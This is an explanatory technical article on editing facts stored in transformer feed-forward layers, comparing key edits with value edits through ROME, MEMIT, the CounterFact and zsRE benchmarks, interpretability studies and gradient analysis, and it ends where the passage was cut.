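# Editing Facts in Transformer Feed-Forward Layers: Changing Keys versus Changing Values

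## How a feed-forward layer works as a memory of keys and values

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues, and nearly all current ones use an architecture called the transformer. Training sets the model's weights, a very large set of numbers, and something in those weights makes it complete "The Eiffel Tower is located in" with "Paris". Knowledge editing tries to change one such answer by changing the weights directly, while leaving the model's other answers as they were. Much of this work focuses on the feed-forward layer because it can conveniently be interpreted as a memory. Each row of the layer's first weight matrix, called a key, determines when the matching row of the second matrix, called a value, contributes to the layer's output. Someone who wants "Seattle" in place of "Paris" can therefore change either the keys or the values.

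### The residual stream and the two kinds of layer

A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of blocks. Each block contains an attention layer and a feed-forward layer, and neither of them replaces the vector: each computes something from it and adds the result back in. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream. At any depth it is simply the token's original vector plus the outputs of all the layers so far. For block number $l$,

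$$h^{l} = h^{l-1} + a^{l} + m^{l}$$

where $h$ is the residual stream at one token position, $a$ the output of the attention layer and $m$ the output of the feed-forward layer. (In some models, GPT-J among them, the two layers of a block run side by side and not in sequence, but the sum has the same form.) After the last block, one more matrix converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary.

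The residual stream is a sum, so whatever a layer adds stays in it unless a later layer cancels it. A small change to a single middle layer can therefore determine the model's final answer. It can also have side effects, because every later layer computes its output from the altered stream.

Attention moves information from one token position to another. In the Eiffel Tower prompt, the model makes its prediction at the word "in", several tokens after the name, and only attention can carry information across that gap. The feed-forward layer works on each position separately, using the same weights at every position. It also holds two thirds of the weights in each block. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, count $8d^2$ weights per block for the feed-forward layer and $4d^2$ for attention, where $d$ is the length of the residual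 vector. The feed-forward layer is usually $4d$ wide inside, so each of its two matrices has $4d^2$ weights.

### A weighted sum of stored values

With small constant terms left out, the layer computes

$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = f(x \cdot K^{\top}) \cdot V$$

Here $x$ is the input vector, taken from the residual stream after a rescaling step. $K$ and $V$ are the two weight matrices, each with $d_m$ rows of $d$ numbers, and $f$ is a nonlinear function applied to each number separately. The classic choice for $f$ is ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged.

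The formula is easier to follow one row at a time. Row $i$ of $K$ is a key, $k_i$. The layer takes the inner product of the input with that key (multiply the entries in pairs, add up the products), which comes out large when the two vectors point in similar directions. Applying $f$ gives the coefficient $c_i = f(x \cdot k_i)$. Row $i$ of $V$ is the paired value, $v_i$, and the layer's output is the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its coefficient:

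$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{d_m} c_i \, v_i$$

A key and its value form one memory cell, which many papers call a neuron. The 16-layer model Geva and colleagues examined has $d = 1024$ and $d_m = 4096$, so it contains 65,536 cells.

A layer with two cells and vectors of length two illustrates all of this. Let the keys be $k_1 = (1, 1)$ and $k_2 = (1, -1)$, the values be $v_1 = (1, 0)$ and $v_2 = (0, 1)$, and $f$ be ReLU.

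- For the input $(1, 0)$ both inner products equal 1. The coefficients are $(1, 1)$ and the output is $v_1 + v_2 = (1, 1)$.
- For the input $(0, 1)$ the inner products are 1 and −1. ReLU sets the second to zero, the coefficients are $(1, 0)$, and the output is $v_1 = (1, 0)$.

(The output repeats the coefficients only because the two values happen to be the unit vectors.)

Changing $v_2$ from $(0, 1)$ to $(0, 3)$ is a value edit. The second cell is active on the same inputs as before but contributes a different vector, so the output for $(1, 0)$ becomes $(1, 3)$. The output for $(0, 1)$ does not change, because the second cell is inactive on that input. A key edit leaves the values as they were and changes which inputs activate the cell. With the original $v_2$ restored, changing $k_2$ from $(1, -1)$ to $(1, 1)$ makes the second cell active on $(0, 1)$ too, and the output for that input changes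 from $(1, 0)$ to $(1, 1)$.

The word "memory" comes from an older design, the neural memory network, which also compares an input with a list of keys and returns a mixture of the paired values. Geva and colleagues point out that the only difference is that the memory network passes its inner products through softmax, which makes the coefficients positive and makes them add up to one, while the standard feed-forward layer does not normalise them. In the toy layer, softmax would turn the coefficients for $(0, 1)$ into roughly 0.88 and 0.12. Every cell would have a coefficient above zero, and a stronger match for one key would lower the coefficients of all the others. In a real feed-forward layer, each cell's coefficient depends only on the input and its own key.

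Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2022) report in *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* that the transformer's inventors made this observation in an appendix to one version of their original paper. Sukhbaatar and colleagues built on it in 2019 by moving the feed-forward weights into the attention layer as a fixed set of extra keys and values. Geva and colleagues then asked which patterns in text the keys of a trained model respond to. The output of any layer of this shape can be written as a weighted sum of values, even if the layer is filled with random numbers, so it takes empirical evidence to show whether a particular cell corresponds to anything a person would recognise as knowledge.

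### Gated layers

Models of the Llama family use a feed-forward layer with three matrices. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Study on Updating Key-Value Memories in Transformer Feed-Forward Layers*, write it as

$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = \left( \mathrm{Swish}(x \cdot K_{\text{gate}}^{\top}) \otimes (x \cdot K_{\text{up}}^{\top}) \right) \cdot V_{\text{down}}$$

where $\otimes$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry and Swish is a smooth relative of ReLU, $\mathrm{Swish}(z) = z / (1 + e^{-z})$. The usual name for this design is SwiGLU. Each cell now has two rows that face the input, one in the gate matrix and one in the up matrix, and its coefficient is the product of what the two yield. The down matrix then does what $V$ does in the plain layer.

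Qiu and colleagues accordingly count both gate and up as keys and down as values. This grouping is sensible because the gate and up matrices affect the output only through the coefficients. However, a gated cell can add or subtract its value, while a plain ReLU cell can only add its value or contribute nothing. For example, a gated cell with gate row $(1, 1)$ and up row $(1, -1)$ has the coefficient $\mathrm{Swish}(1) \times 1 \approx 0.73$ for the input $(1, 0)$ and $\mathrm{Swish}(1) \times (-1) \approx -0.73$ for $(0, 1)$. A key edit in a Llama-type model can therefore reverse the sign of a contribution as well as switch it on and off, and it can be made in the gate row or the up row.

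### Two meanings of "key" and "value"

The literature on editing uses "key" and "value" in incompatible ways. For Geva and colleagues, as for Qiu and colleagues, keys and values are rows of weights. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) use the words differently in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, which introduced the editing method ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). They treat the second matrix alone as the memory. Their key is what goes into that matrix, the full list of coefficients for a given input, and their value is what comes out, the output of the whole layer. They note that this differs from the view of Geva and colleagues, in which each neuron is its own entry.

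| | Usage of Geva and colleagues | Usage of Meng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Key | one row of the first matrix ($d$ numbers) | all the coefficients for one input ($d_m$ numbers) |
| Value | one row of the second matrix ($d$ numbers) | the layer's output for that input ($d$ numbers) |
| What these are | weights, the same for every input | activations, new for every input |
| Where the memory is | both matrices together | the second matrix |

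The toy layer with the edited value $v_2 = (0, 3)$ shows how much the two usages differ. In the first usage, the layer's keys are $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$ for every input. In the second, the input $(1, 0)$ has the key $(1, 1)$ and the value $(1, 3)$, while the input $(0, 1)$ has the key $(1, 0)$ and the value $(1, 0)$.

ROME changes only the second matrix, although papers in the second tradition describe such an edit as "inserting a new key-value pair", which sounds like a change to both. ROME runs the model on texts that end in the subject's name and records the coefficients. It then works out which layer output would make the model give the new answer, and solves an equation for a second matrix that turns the coefficients into that output. In either vocabulary, a change to the second matrix is a value edit, so ROME is a value edit. So is its successor MEMIT, which Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues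 (2022) designed, in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, to write thousands of facts at once by spreading the changes over several layers. The basic fine-tuning baseline in the ROME paper is also a value edit, since it trains only the second matrix of a single layer.

The second usage persists. *Beyond Local Edits* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) still takes the entire activation as the key and the output matrix as the only thing an editor may change. It describes locate-then-edit methods as a dominant paradigm in recent work. These methods, which include ROME and MEMIT, pick a layer thought to hold a fact and then rewrite its output matrix. Much of what the field has learned about editing facts is therefore about editing values. Below, "key" and "value" always mean rows of weights, and "activation vector" means what ROME calls a key.

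"Key" and "value" sometimes have two other meanings. Attention layers also have keys and values, but the model computes these afresh from the tokens of each text, and they are unrelated to the ones described here. Irie and colleagues also show that any linear layer trained by gradient descent can be rewritten as its starting weights plus a memory of its entire training history. The keys in that memory are the inputs the layer received during training, and the values are the error signals used to correct it. In this sense, each of the two feed-forward matrices is a key-value memory by itself.

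### Facts and edits

Research on editing defines a fact narrowly, as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Eiffel Tower, located in, Paris). A template turns the subject and relation into a prompt, and researchers say the model "knows" the fact if it continues the prompt with the object. An edit request changes only the object, for example from Paris to Seattle, and the edited model should then continue the same prompt with "Seattle".

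Meng and colleagues warn in both papers that such a fact and its reverse count as separate associations, so changing both takes two edits. "Tim Cook is the CEO of Apple" and "The CEO of Apple is Tim Cook" are an example. The MEMIT paper also excludes spatial and temporal reasoning, mathematics and procedural knowledge from what its triples cover. The editing results concern short encyclopaedic statements, and it would be rash to extend them to beliefs in general.

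Qiu and colleagues use the Eiffel Tower to contrast the two kinds of edit. Suppose one cell has a key that matches the prompt and a value that raises the probability of "Paris". A value edit retrains that value until it raises the probability of "Seattle" instead. A key edit leaves the value unchanged and retrains keys until the prompt strongly activates a cell whose value already raises the probability of "Seattle". This is a simplification, because a typical input activates hundreds of cells in a layer and no single cell need hold the answer. The experiment makes the same distinction by using ordinary gradient training to raise the probability of the new object, updating either the first matrix (the keys) or the second (the values) while the rest of the model stays frozen.

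The comparison extends to fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on new examples. The usual way to fine-tune with few trainable parameters is LoRA, which freezes a weight matrix and trains a small addition to it. This addition is the product of two thin matrices whose shared inner dimension is called the rank. In experiments by Qiu and colleagues on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, applying LoRA at rank 8 to one of the three kinds of feed-forward matrix made the trainable part 0.057% of the model.

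### CounterFact, zsRE and the editing score

A successful edit meets at least three criteria. The model should give the new answer to the prompt used for the edit (efficacy) and to rewordings of that prompt (paraphrase, which some papers call generalization), while its answers about other subjects should stay the same (specificity, or locality). If an edit works on the original prompt but fails on paraphrases, it has changed little more than the model's response to one sentence. An edit that fails on specificity changes other facts too. For example, an edit meant to relocate the Eiffel Tower to Seattle may also make the model place other Paris landmarks there.

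Most of the test prompts come from two datasets. One, zsRE (zero-shot relation extraction), began as a question-answering task, and other researchers later adapted it to editing. Each record in the version that Meng and colleagues used for ROME has a factual statement, a paraphrase of it, and an unrelated statement drawn at random from the rest of the data. The requested answers are true, so an edit on zsRE usually corrects or completes what the model has learned.

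CounterFact, a dataset introduced in the ROME paper, tests edits that replace true facts with false ones. In each of its 21,919 records, the new object is a wrong answer of the right type that the model initially rates as less likely than the true one, so an edit cannot succeed by slightly raising the probability of an answer that was already likely. One record changes the American footballer Percy Snow's position from linebacker to goaltender. Its two paraphrase prompts are harder than plain rewordings because they open with an irrelevant sentence before mentioning Snow's position.

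The main difference is the specificity test. CounterFact gives each record ten neighbourhood prompts about subjects that share the original object, such as other linebackers for Snow, or the Louvre and the Champs-Élysées for the Eiffel Tower. Meng and colleagues chose these subjects because they expected a model to represent them similarly, which would make an edit most likely to spill over onto them. Their results support this. Fine-tuning GPT-2 XL on single facts barely changed specificity on zsRE (23.2%, against 24.2% for the untouched model) but lowered it from 78.1% to 40.4% on CounterFact, so a good specificity score on zsRE is weak evidence that an edit did no damage.

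The two datasets also use different definitions of success, which the MEMIT paper gives side by side. On zsRE, the right object has to be the model's single most probable answer. On CounterFact, the new object only has to be more probable than the old one (for efficacy and paraphrase), or the old one more probable than the new one (for neighbours). If an edited model gave the new object "Seattle" 4%, the old object "Paris" 3% and "France" 30%, the edit would succeed by CounterFact's definition and fail by zsRE's. Percentages from the two datasets are therefore not comparable, and neither scale runs from 0 to 100 in practice. Before any editing, GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, has a specificity of about 83% on CounterFact but only about 27% on zsRE, because it gets only about a quarter of the zsRE questions right.

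Papers usually combine the three measures in one score, their harmonic mean:

$$S = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{E} + \frac{1}{P} + \frac{1}{N}}$$

with $E$ for efficacy, $P$ for paraphrase and $N$ for specificity. The harmonic mean stays close to the lowest of its inputs. When Meng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J on CounterFact facts, they measured an efficacy of 100%, a paraphrase score of 96.6% and a specificity of 10.3%. The ordinary average would be a respectable 69. The harmonic mean is 25.5, barely above the 23.6 of a model that nobody has edited at all, which seems the right verdict on a method that changes the target and nearly everything around it. The drawback is that two methods with the same score may have failed in opposite ways, so the separate figures are usually worth more than the total.

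Both papers by Meng and colleagues also check longer generated text for repetitiveness and agreement with the new fact, since a model can pass every probability test and still produce "baseball baseball baseball". All of these tests sample only a few prompts around each edit. To try to test beyond those prompts, Liu and colleagues added random noise to the numerical representation of a prompt and compared the model's internal state before and after editing, on a scale where 100 means no change. AlphaEdit, a recent locate-then-edit method, scored only 67.7 on this measure with GPT-2 XL, although its CounterFact specificity was 70.1%, not far below the unedited model's 78.7%. A changed internal state does not necessarily lead to a wrong answer, but testing ten neighbourhood prompts per fact would not reveal the change.

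## What keys and values correspond to in trained models

Choosing which weights to edit would be simple if each memory cell had a recognisable meaning. Since 2020, researchers have looked for such meanings by examining the weights of trained models without changing them. In the early studies, people labelled a few hundred cells by hand. Newer studies also score cells automatically and compare them with units learned by a separate network, and their results are less clear-cut.

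### Patterns that activate a key

Geva and colleagues drew ten keys at random from each of the 16 layers of a model trained on Wikipedia text. They computed each key's coefficient for every prefix of every sentence in the training data ("I", "I love", "I love dogs"). For each key, a graduate student in language processing read the 25 prefixes with the highest coefficients and noted any pattern that recurred in at least three. The students labelled a pattern "shallow" if it was a repeated word or phrase and "semantic" if it was a shared topic.

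The annotators found at least one pattern for every key, and 3.6 on average. Between 65% and 80% of the prefixes fitted a pattern. The top prefixes for one key in the first layer all ended in "substitutes". Those for a key in the last layer were about television shows and had no obvious wording in common. Shallow patterns dominated layers 1 to 9, and semantic patterns dominated layers 10 to 16.

In a second test, which needed no human labels, Geva and colleagues took 1,600 keys, deleted one token from each of every key's top 50 prefixes, and measured how much the coefficient changed. Deleting a token at the end of the prefix changed the coefficient more than deleting one at the beginning, but deleting the last token had less effect in the upper layers. This would be expected if upper-layer keys respond to a topic and lower-layer keys to a final word.

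Three prefixes out of 25 is a low threshold, though, and only one person labelled each key. Geva and colleagues argued that three matches would be unlikely among sentences drawn at random, but they did not give the annotators keys from an untrained network for comparison.

### Reading a value through the vocabulary

A value has the same dimension as the residual stream, so it can be multiplied by the matrix the model uses to turn its final vector into token probabilities. If $e_w$ is that matrix's row for token $w$, the token's score is the inner product $e_w \cdot v_i$, and softmax converts the scores into a probability distribution. This is usually called vocabulary projection.

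Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens, with the rows $(2, 0)$ for "Paris", $(0, 2)$ for "Seattle" and $(1, 1)$ for "the". The value $(1, 0)$ gives them scores of 2, 0 and 1, which softmax turns into probabilities of about 67%, 9% and 24%. A coefficient of 2 would double the scores and sharpen the distribution without changing the tokens' order. A negative coefficient, which a gated layer allows, would reverse the order and put "Seattle" first. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) therefore count each gated cell as two units, one for each sign of its coefficient.

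If a cell stores what comes next after a pattern, its value's top token should match the token that follows the text that most strongly activates its key. Geva and colleagues checked this for every cell in the model. The tokens almost never matched in layers 1 to 10. From layer 11 the match rate rose, peaking at 3.5%, compared with 0.0004% for a token picked at random from the vocabulary. That baseline is very weak, since always guessing a common word such as "the" would also beat it easily.

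The matches are concentrated in cells whose values strongly favour one token. Of the 100 values with the most confident top token, 97 were in layers 11 to 16, and 46 had at least one matching text among their key's top 50. In one of the best cases, a value in layer 15 has "part" as its top token, and "part" is the next word in 92% of its key's top texts, such as "owing in large". But these best cases are stock phrases, and completing a stock phrase is quite different from storing a fact such as the location of the Eiffel Tower.

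Geva and colleagues suggest that projection may fail in the lower layers because those layers represent tokens differently from the final layer. An unreadable value in layer 3 is therefore poor evidence that the value holds no information.

### Values as groups of related tokens

A single top token turned out to be too narrow a test, so in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) looked at each value's 30 highest-scoring tokens. They sampled ten values per layer, 280 in all, from the same Wikipedia model and the 12-layer GPT-2, and asked annotators to find any concept shared by at least four of the 30 tokens. One GPT-2 value had "drinks", "coffee", "tea", "soda", "burgers", "bar" and "sushi" among its top tokens. Another value gave high scores to adverbs such as "largely" and "rapidly".

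This time, annotators also judged a control set of random vectors with the same mean and spread as the real values. In the Wikipedia model, they could assign 55.1% of the real values' top tokens to a concept, against 22.7% for the random vectors. The figures for GPT-2 were 37% and 16%. Readable values appeared in every layer, including the lower ones where the top-token test had failed. But annotators also found concepts in the random vectors, and most of GPT-2's top tokens fitted no concept. The annotators saw the tokens without context, and many were word fragments or rare words, so Geva and colleagues think the counts are too low.

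The 2022 paper also works out what a readable value does to the prediction. If the model made its prediction straight after a cell added $c_i v_i$ to the residual vector $x$, the probability of token $w$ would be

$$p(w) \propto \exp(e_w \cdot x)\,\exp(c_i \, e_w \cdot v_i)$$

Leaving out the rescaling step that some models apply, the cell multiplies each token's weight by a factor that depends on the cell's coefficient and value. In the three-token example, a coefficient of 1 multiplies the odds of "Paris" against "Seattle" by $e^2$, about 7.4, and a coefficient of 2 multiplies them by about 55. A key edit changes the factor through the coefficient $c_i$, and a value edit changes it through the value $v_i$.

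Cells could make a token the top prediction by raising its score or by lowering the scores of its rivals. Geva and colleagues tested this by taking the ten cells that contributed most to each layer's output and recording their scores $c_i \, e_w \cdot v_i$ for individual tokens. In a 24-layer GPT-2, tokens that rose to first place and stayed there had an average score of 1.3 from these cells, with an average maximum of 8.5. Tokens that lost first place had an average score of 0.1, so on balance the cells did not push them down, and other tokens overtook them. The last few layers are an exception, with some strongly negative scores for the leading token. If facts work the same way, an edit could make "Seattle" the top prediction while leaving in place whatever promotes "Paris".

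To make GPT-2 less toxic, Geva and colleagues also picked ten values that promote words such as "safe" and "thank" and fixed their coefficients at 3 for every input. The share of toxic completions on a difficult set of prompts fell from 58.5% to 30.8%, but general prediction quality got somewhat worse. Like a key edit, this changed how strongly the values were used without changing the values themselves, but the change from a key edit would depend on the input.

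### Comparison with sparse autoencoders

By the time of these studies many researchers already suspected that single cells were the wrong thing to read, because one cell often responds to several unrelated things. The most popular alternative is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that someone trains separately on the activations of a finished model. It takes a vector $x$ from the model and tries to reproduce it:

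$$\hat{x} = \mathrm{ReLU}(x W_{\text{enc}} + b_{\text{enc}})\, W_{\text{dec}} + b_{\text{dec}}$$

A sparse autoencoder has a wide middle layer, and training penalises it for having many nonzero entries there. It must therefore rebuild each vector from a few "features", each of which ideally has one meaning. A transcoder is similar, but it predicts a feed-forward layer's output from its input.

Apart from the penalty, this is the same formula as the feed-forward layer, with the encoder in place of the keys and the decoder in place of the values. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) therefore evaluates the original cells with SAEBench, a set of tests designed for autoencoders. In the description test, a language model reads texts that activate a feature, writes a short description of it, and then uses the description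 to predict which of 14 new texts activate it. Most of the 14 do not activate it, so even a vague description can score well, which makes the score of an untrained network an important reference point. One author also examined 50 units of each kind without knowing their origin, and judged whether the ten texts that activated each unit most had a superficial pattern (such as one particular word), a conceptual one, or none.

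The results for the middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, an open model from Google, were as follows.

| Unit | Description score | Superficial | Conceptual | No clear pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward cells | 0.710 | 6 | 8 | 36 |
| Feed-forward cells, ten strongest per token | 0.772 | 9 | 9 | 32 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 0.782 | 6 | 9 | 35 |
| Transcoder features | 0.790 | 16 | 11 | 23 |
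| Cells of an untrained network | 0.679 | not rated | not rated | not rated |

Keeping only the ten strongest cells for each token almost closes the gap to the autoencoder, and Llama-3.1-8B shows the same pattern (0.807 against 0.817). The autoencoders were better at separating correlated concepts such as gender and profession, but Ye and colleagues found that test unstable. The original cells were less redundant, since they did not split a simple concept, such as "starts with S", over several units.

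Cells described as "nearly as interpretable" can still be hard to interpret. All the description scores are within about 0.11 of an untrained network's, and the human rater saw no clear pattern in 36 of 50 cells. In the earlier study, every key had at least one pattern. Both results can be correct, because the models differ and the earlier study counted patterns found in just three of 25 texts, which are much easier to find than the clear patterns across ten texts that the newer study looked for. The newer result is the better guide to what an editor would find in a randomly chosen cell.

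Other evidence favours the autoencoders more strongly. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a study of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet that first appeared in 2024, found that randomly chosen autoencoder features were significantly more interpretable than randomly chosen cells, which typically activated in several unrelated contexts. Most of the features (82%) had no correlation above 0.3 with any cell, so they were not just copies of cells.

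Shabalin and Piotrowski offer a partial explanation for the disagreement. In Gemma 3 4B, a cell's strongest activations were about as consistent in meaning as a transcoder feature's. When they sampled from the whole range of activations, the cells were noticeably less consistent than the features. A study that shows people only the texts that activate a cell most strongly will therefore make cells look more consistent than they are in ordinary use.

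Shabalin and Piotrowski also found that many transcoder features have nearly the same input and output directions as a single cell. Such features account for more than half of all feature activity in the late layers of several models. They are also the most reproducible. When Shabalin and Piotrowski trained a transcoder with 32,000 features twice from different random starting points, about 9,800 features recurred, and 7,600 of those each matched a single cell. This suggests that many of the other features come from the transcoder's training rather than the model, though the study relied on automated measures and included no systematic human evaluation.

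Transcoders had a feature that responded to a given two-word phrase in 75.6% of the 1,500 cases tested, while single cells almost never did. In a mixture-of-experts model, which has far more cells, the figure for cells was 20.1%. The subject of a fact is often a two-word phrase, like "Eiffel Tower", so an editor is unlikely to find a key reserved for it.

### One cell has several patterns and one prediction needs many cells

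A key in layer 5 of the Wikipedia model illustrates the first problem. Most of its top texts end in the word "press", whether they are about pressing a button, a press conference or a wrestling move called the Gorilla press. A few are about the news media, and one of those ends in "news". The key responds to both a word and a topic, which only partly overlap.

A cell's apparent function also depends on the texts used to test it. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, studied cells in Llama 3 that matter for sums written as equations, as Python code and as word problems. They labelled each cell by what activates it or what follows from it, such as operands in a certain range or results with a certain digit pattern, and one cell could have several labels. The labels overlapped a good deal between formats, but on average only 30.6% of the shared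 cells in the 8-billion-parameter model had exactly the same labels in all three.

This problem affects both kinds of edit. Changing a value changes the output for every text that activates its key, so an edit to the "press" cell would affect text about video games as well as journalism. Changing a key changes when a whole group of tokens becomes more likely, so making the "drinks" cell respond to a new prompt to produce "coffee" would also raise the probability of "tea".

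The second problem is that single cells rarely determine a prediction. Geva and colleagues ran 4,000 new prefixes through the Wikipedia model and found that 10% to 50% of a layer's cells were active at once. In at least 68% of cases, the layer's top token was not the top token of any of its cells. The exceptions were often easy cases, with very short prefixes or common words such as "the" and "of" as the answer.

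Later work on larger models supports this. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, needed about 200 cells to account for subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. For a question asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas, they found 257 cells that strongly influenced the answer, spread from the first layers to the last. They could sort 23 of these into groups with roles such as "Texas" and "say Austin", although one of the three "say Austin" cells had the description "words ending in 'un'". The 257 cells are a small fraction of the model's total, but far too many for an editor to treat as one entry in a table.

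Cells also combine to express concepts that no single cell expresses. Shabalin and Piotrowski had Gemma 3 4B translate the Russian word for "red" and found three active cells in layer 22, each with several meanings, and no cell dedicated to "red". *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2025) reports that models represent concepts by adding up groups of cells, and that the same cells belong to many groups.

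### A readable value need not store a fact

Even if an editor finds a value whose top tokens are "Paris", "France" and "Louvre", that value contains no subject or relation. It could help the model predict the location of the Eiffel Tower, the birthplace of a painter or the host of the 2024 Olympics, depending on the key and all the other active cells. The example keys that Geva and colleagues give respond to word endings, topics and general relations such as "part of", and none responds specifically to one subject paired with one relation.

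Vocabulary projection also shows only a value's direct effect on the output, not what later layers do with it. Ye and colleagues tested whether intervening on units that looked meaningful could change one fact about an entity, such as Japan's capital, while preserving others, such as its continent. The other facts survived at least 94% of the time, but the intended change succeeded in at most 1.2% of cases, for both feed-forward cells and learned features.

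Some cells clearly affect factual answers. Arora and colleagues found one in layer 23 of Llama 3.1 8B that is active when the model is about to name a state capital. Rescaling only that cell changed the model's top answer from the capital to the state in most of their 50 questions. But the cell works for many states, so it cannot by itself store the fact that the capital of Texas is Austin.

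## What the mathematics predicts about changing keys or values

Since there is no single row to overwrite, editing methods change a whole matrix, using a formula to determine how far each row moves. Gradient descent provides a formula for both keys and values. ROME and MEMIT use a different one, which works only for values. The same algebra also gives an edit's effect on other inputs, exactly for values and approximately for keys.

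### One gradient step on each side

Suppose an editor wants the model to predict "Seattle" after the Eiffel Tower prompt and defines the loss as $-\log p(\text{Seattle})$. Let $x$ be the layer's input at one token position, and let $g$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. The loss rises fastest when the output moves along $g$, so the edit should move the output roughly along $-g$.

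Changing a value $v_i$ by a small vector $\Delta v_i$ changes the output by $c_i \Delta v_i$ and the loss by $c_i (g \cdot \Delta v_i)$. The steepest descent is along $-c_i g$. With a learning rate $\eta$, which sets the size of the step, gradient descent gives

$$\Delta v_i = -\eta \, c_i \, g$$

For a key there are more steps between the weights and the output. A small change $\Delta k_i$ changes the inner product with the input by $\Delta k_i \cdot x$. The coefficient changes by $f'(k_i \cdot x)$ times that amount, where $f'$ is the slope of the nonlinear function, and the output gains or loses that much of $v_i$. Multiplying these factors together gives

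$$\Delta k_i = -\eta \, f'(k_i \cdot x) \, (v_i \cdot g) \, x$$

All the values move along the line of $g$, and those of the most active cells move furthest. All the keys move along the input $x$. If adding more of $v_i$ would lower the loss, $v_i \cdot g$ is negative and the key moves towards $x$, which raises the coefficient. If $v_i$ promotes "Paris", the key moves away from $x$. In a gated layer, the gate row and the up row also move along $x$, scaled by different factors.

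With ReLU, an inactive cell has a coefficient of zero and a slope of zero, so a gradient step changes neither its key nor its value. Gradient descent can therefore edit a key to make the prompt activate a "Seattle" cell more strongly only if the cell is already active. GELU, the smooth function in GPT-2, has a small slope for inactive cells, so gradient descent can still change them somewhat.

*Backward Lens* (Katz, Belinkov and colleagues, 2024) calls this pair of updates "imprint and shift". The update adds copies of the input to the first matrix (the imprint) and moves the second towards the new answer (the shift). In the proof, the layer is rerun on the input used for the edit. The inner product for cell $i$ then changes by $-\eta f'(k_i \cdot x)(v_i \cdot g)\lVert x \rVert^2$, and the value step changes the cell's contribution to the output by $-\eta c_i^2 g$. Since $c_i^2$ is never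 negative, the value step helps even in cells with negative coefficients. The proof does not cover other inputs, so it does not show whether the edit generalises or does damage elsewhere.

The vector $g$ has a simple form at the top of the model. If $e_w$ is the vocabulary row for token $w$, $p_w$ its current probability and $t$ the target token, then, leaving out the final rescaling,

$$-g = (1 - p_t)\, e_t - \sum_{w \neq t} p_w \, e_w$$

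The desired change, $-g$, points towards the target's row and away from the rows of other likely tokens. In the three-token vocabulary used earlier, with rows $(2,0)$ for "Paris", $(0,2)$ for "Seattle" and $(1,1)$ for "the", probabilities of 67%, 9% and 24% give $-g \approx (-1.58, 1.58)$ when the target is "Seattle". Because of the residual stream, $g$ is also one term in the gradient at every earlier layer.

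Katz and colleagues checked these predictions on GPT-2 models and Llama 2 7B, using 100 prompts from CounterFact and one step of plain gradient descent for each. When they edited GPT-2 medium to answer "Paris" after "Lionel Messi plays for", the value update at the word "for" in layer 14 projected most strongly onto "Paris". At the same position, the input that the key update copies projected onto "Team". Each token position contributes its own pair of vectors, so the gradient for a prompt of $n$ tokens has rank at most $n$. Outside the last layer, the measured rank equalled $n$ more than 98.5% of the time, but most positions contributed almost nothing. In GPT-2 XL, the largest updates came from the subject's tokens in the early layers and from the last token of the prompt around the second quarter of the layers.

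They also replaced the gradient with the target token's vocabulary row and added it to a single second-layer matrix, in proportion to the coefficients at the last token. This value edit needs no backward pass. On 1,000 CounterFact records, it performed about as well as ROME on the edited prompts but worse on paraphrases and specificity. The target's vocabulary row is therefore enough to change the answer to one prompt, but a more careful choice of activation vector and output helps when the wording or the subject changes.

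### Effects on other inputs

Let $x'$ be the layer's input on some other prompt, and let $c(x)$ be the activation vector for $x$. After one value step, the output at $x'$ changes by

$$\sum_i c_i(x')\,\Delta v_i = -\eta \, \big(c(x) \cdot c(x')\big)\, g$$

This is exact, because a value edit does not change the coefficients in its own layer. For a key step the corresponding result is a first-order approximation, valid for small steps:

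$$-\eta \,(x \cdot x') \sum_i f'_i(x)\, f'_i(x')\,(v_i \cdot g)\, v_i$$

Here $f'_i(x)$ is short for $f'(k_i \cdot x)$. A value edit made for an input $x$ also affects inputs that activate the same cells as $x$. A key edit also affects inputs that are similar to $x$ and share active cells with it.

The two steps also generally move the output in different directions. The value step moves it along $-g$, even if no stored value points that way, while the key step can only move it by a combination of existing values. In the Wikipedia model that Geva and colleagues studied, an input activates roughly 410 to 2,050 of a layer's cells, and the output has 1,024 dimensions. With 410 active cells, the key step cannot move the output in most directions. With 2,050, the active values may well span the whole space, but a single gradient step on the keys will not usually move the output exactly along $-g$.

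*Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (Wang and Sato, 2025) constructs an extreme case by hand, a feed-forward layer with one cell for every token in the vocabulary. Each cell's key is its token's vector, and its value encodes the log-probabilities of all possible next tokens. If the token vectors are orthogonal, each input activates only its own cell, so a value edit can change what follows one token without affecting predictions after other tokens. A key step could only make the existing prediction stronger or weaker. But this layer needs as many cells as there are tokens, and a trained layer reuses its cells far more heavily.

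Editors normally take many steps rather than one. If only one layer changes and the edit uses one token position, the input $x$ and, for a value edit, the activation vector stay the same throughout. After any number of plain gradient steps, a value edit that has moved the output at $x$ by $s$ has therefore moved the output at $x'$ by

$$\frac{c(x) \cdot c(x')}{\lVert c(x) \rVert^2}\, s$$

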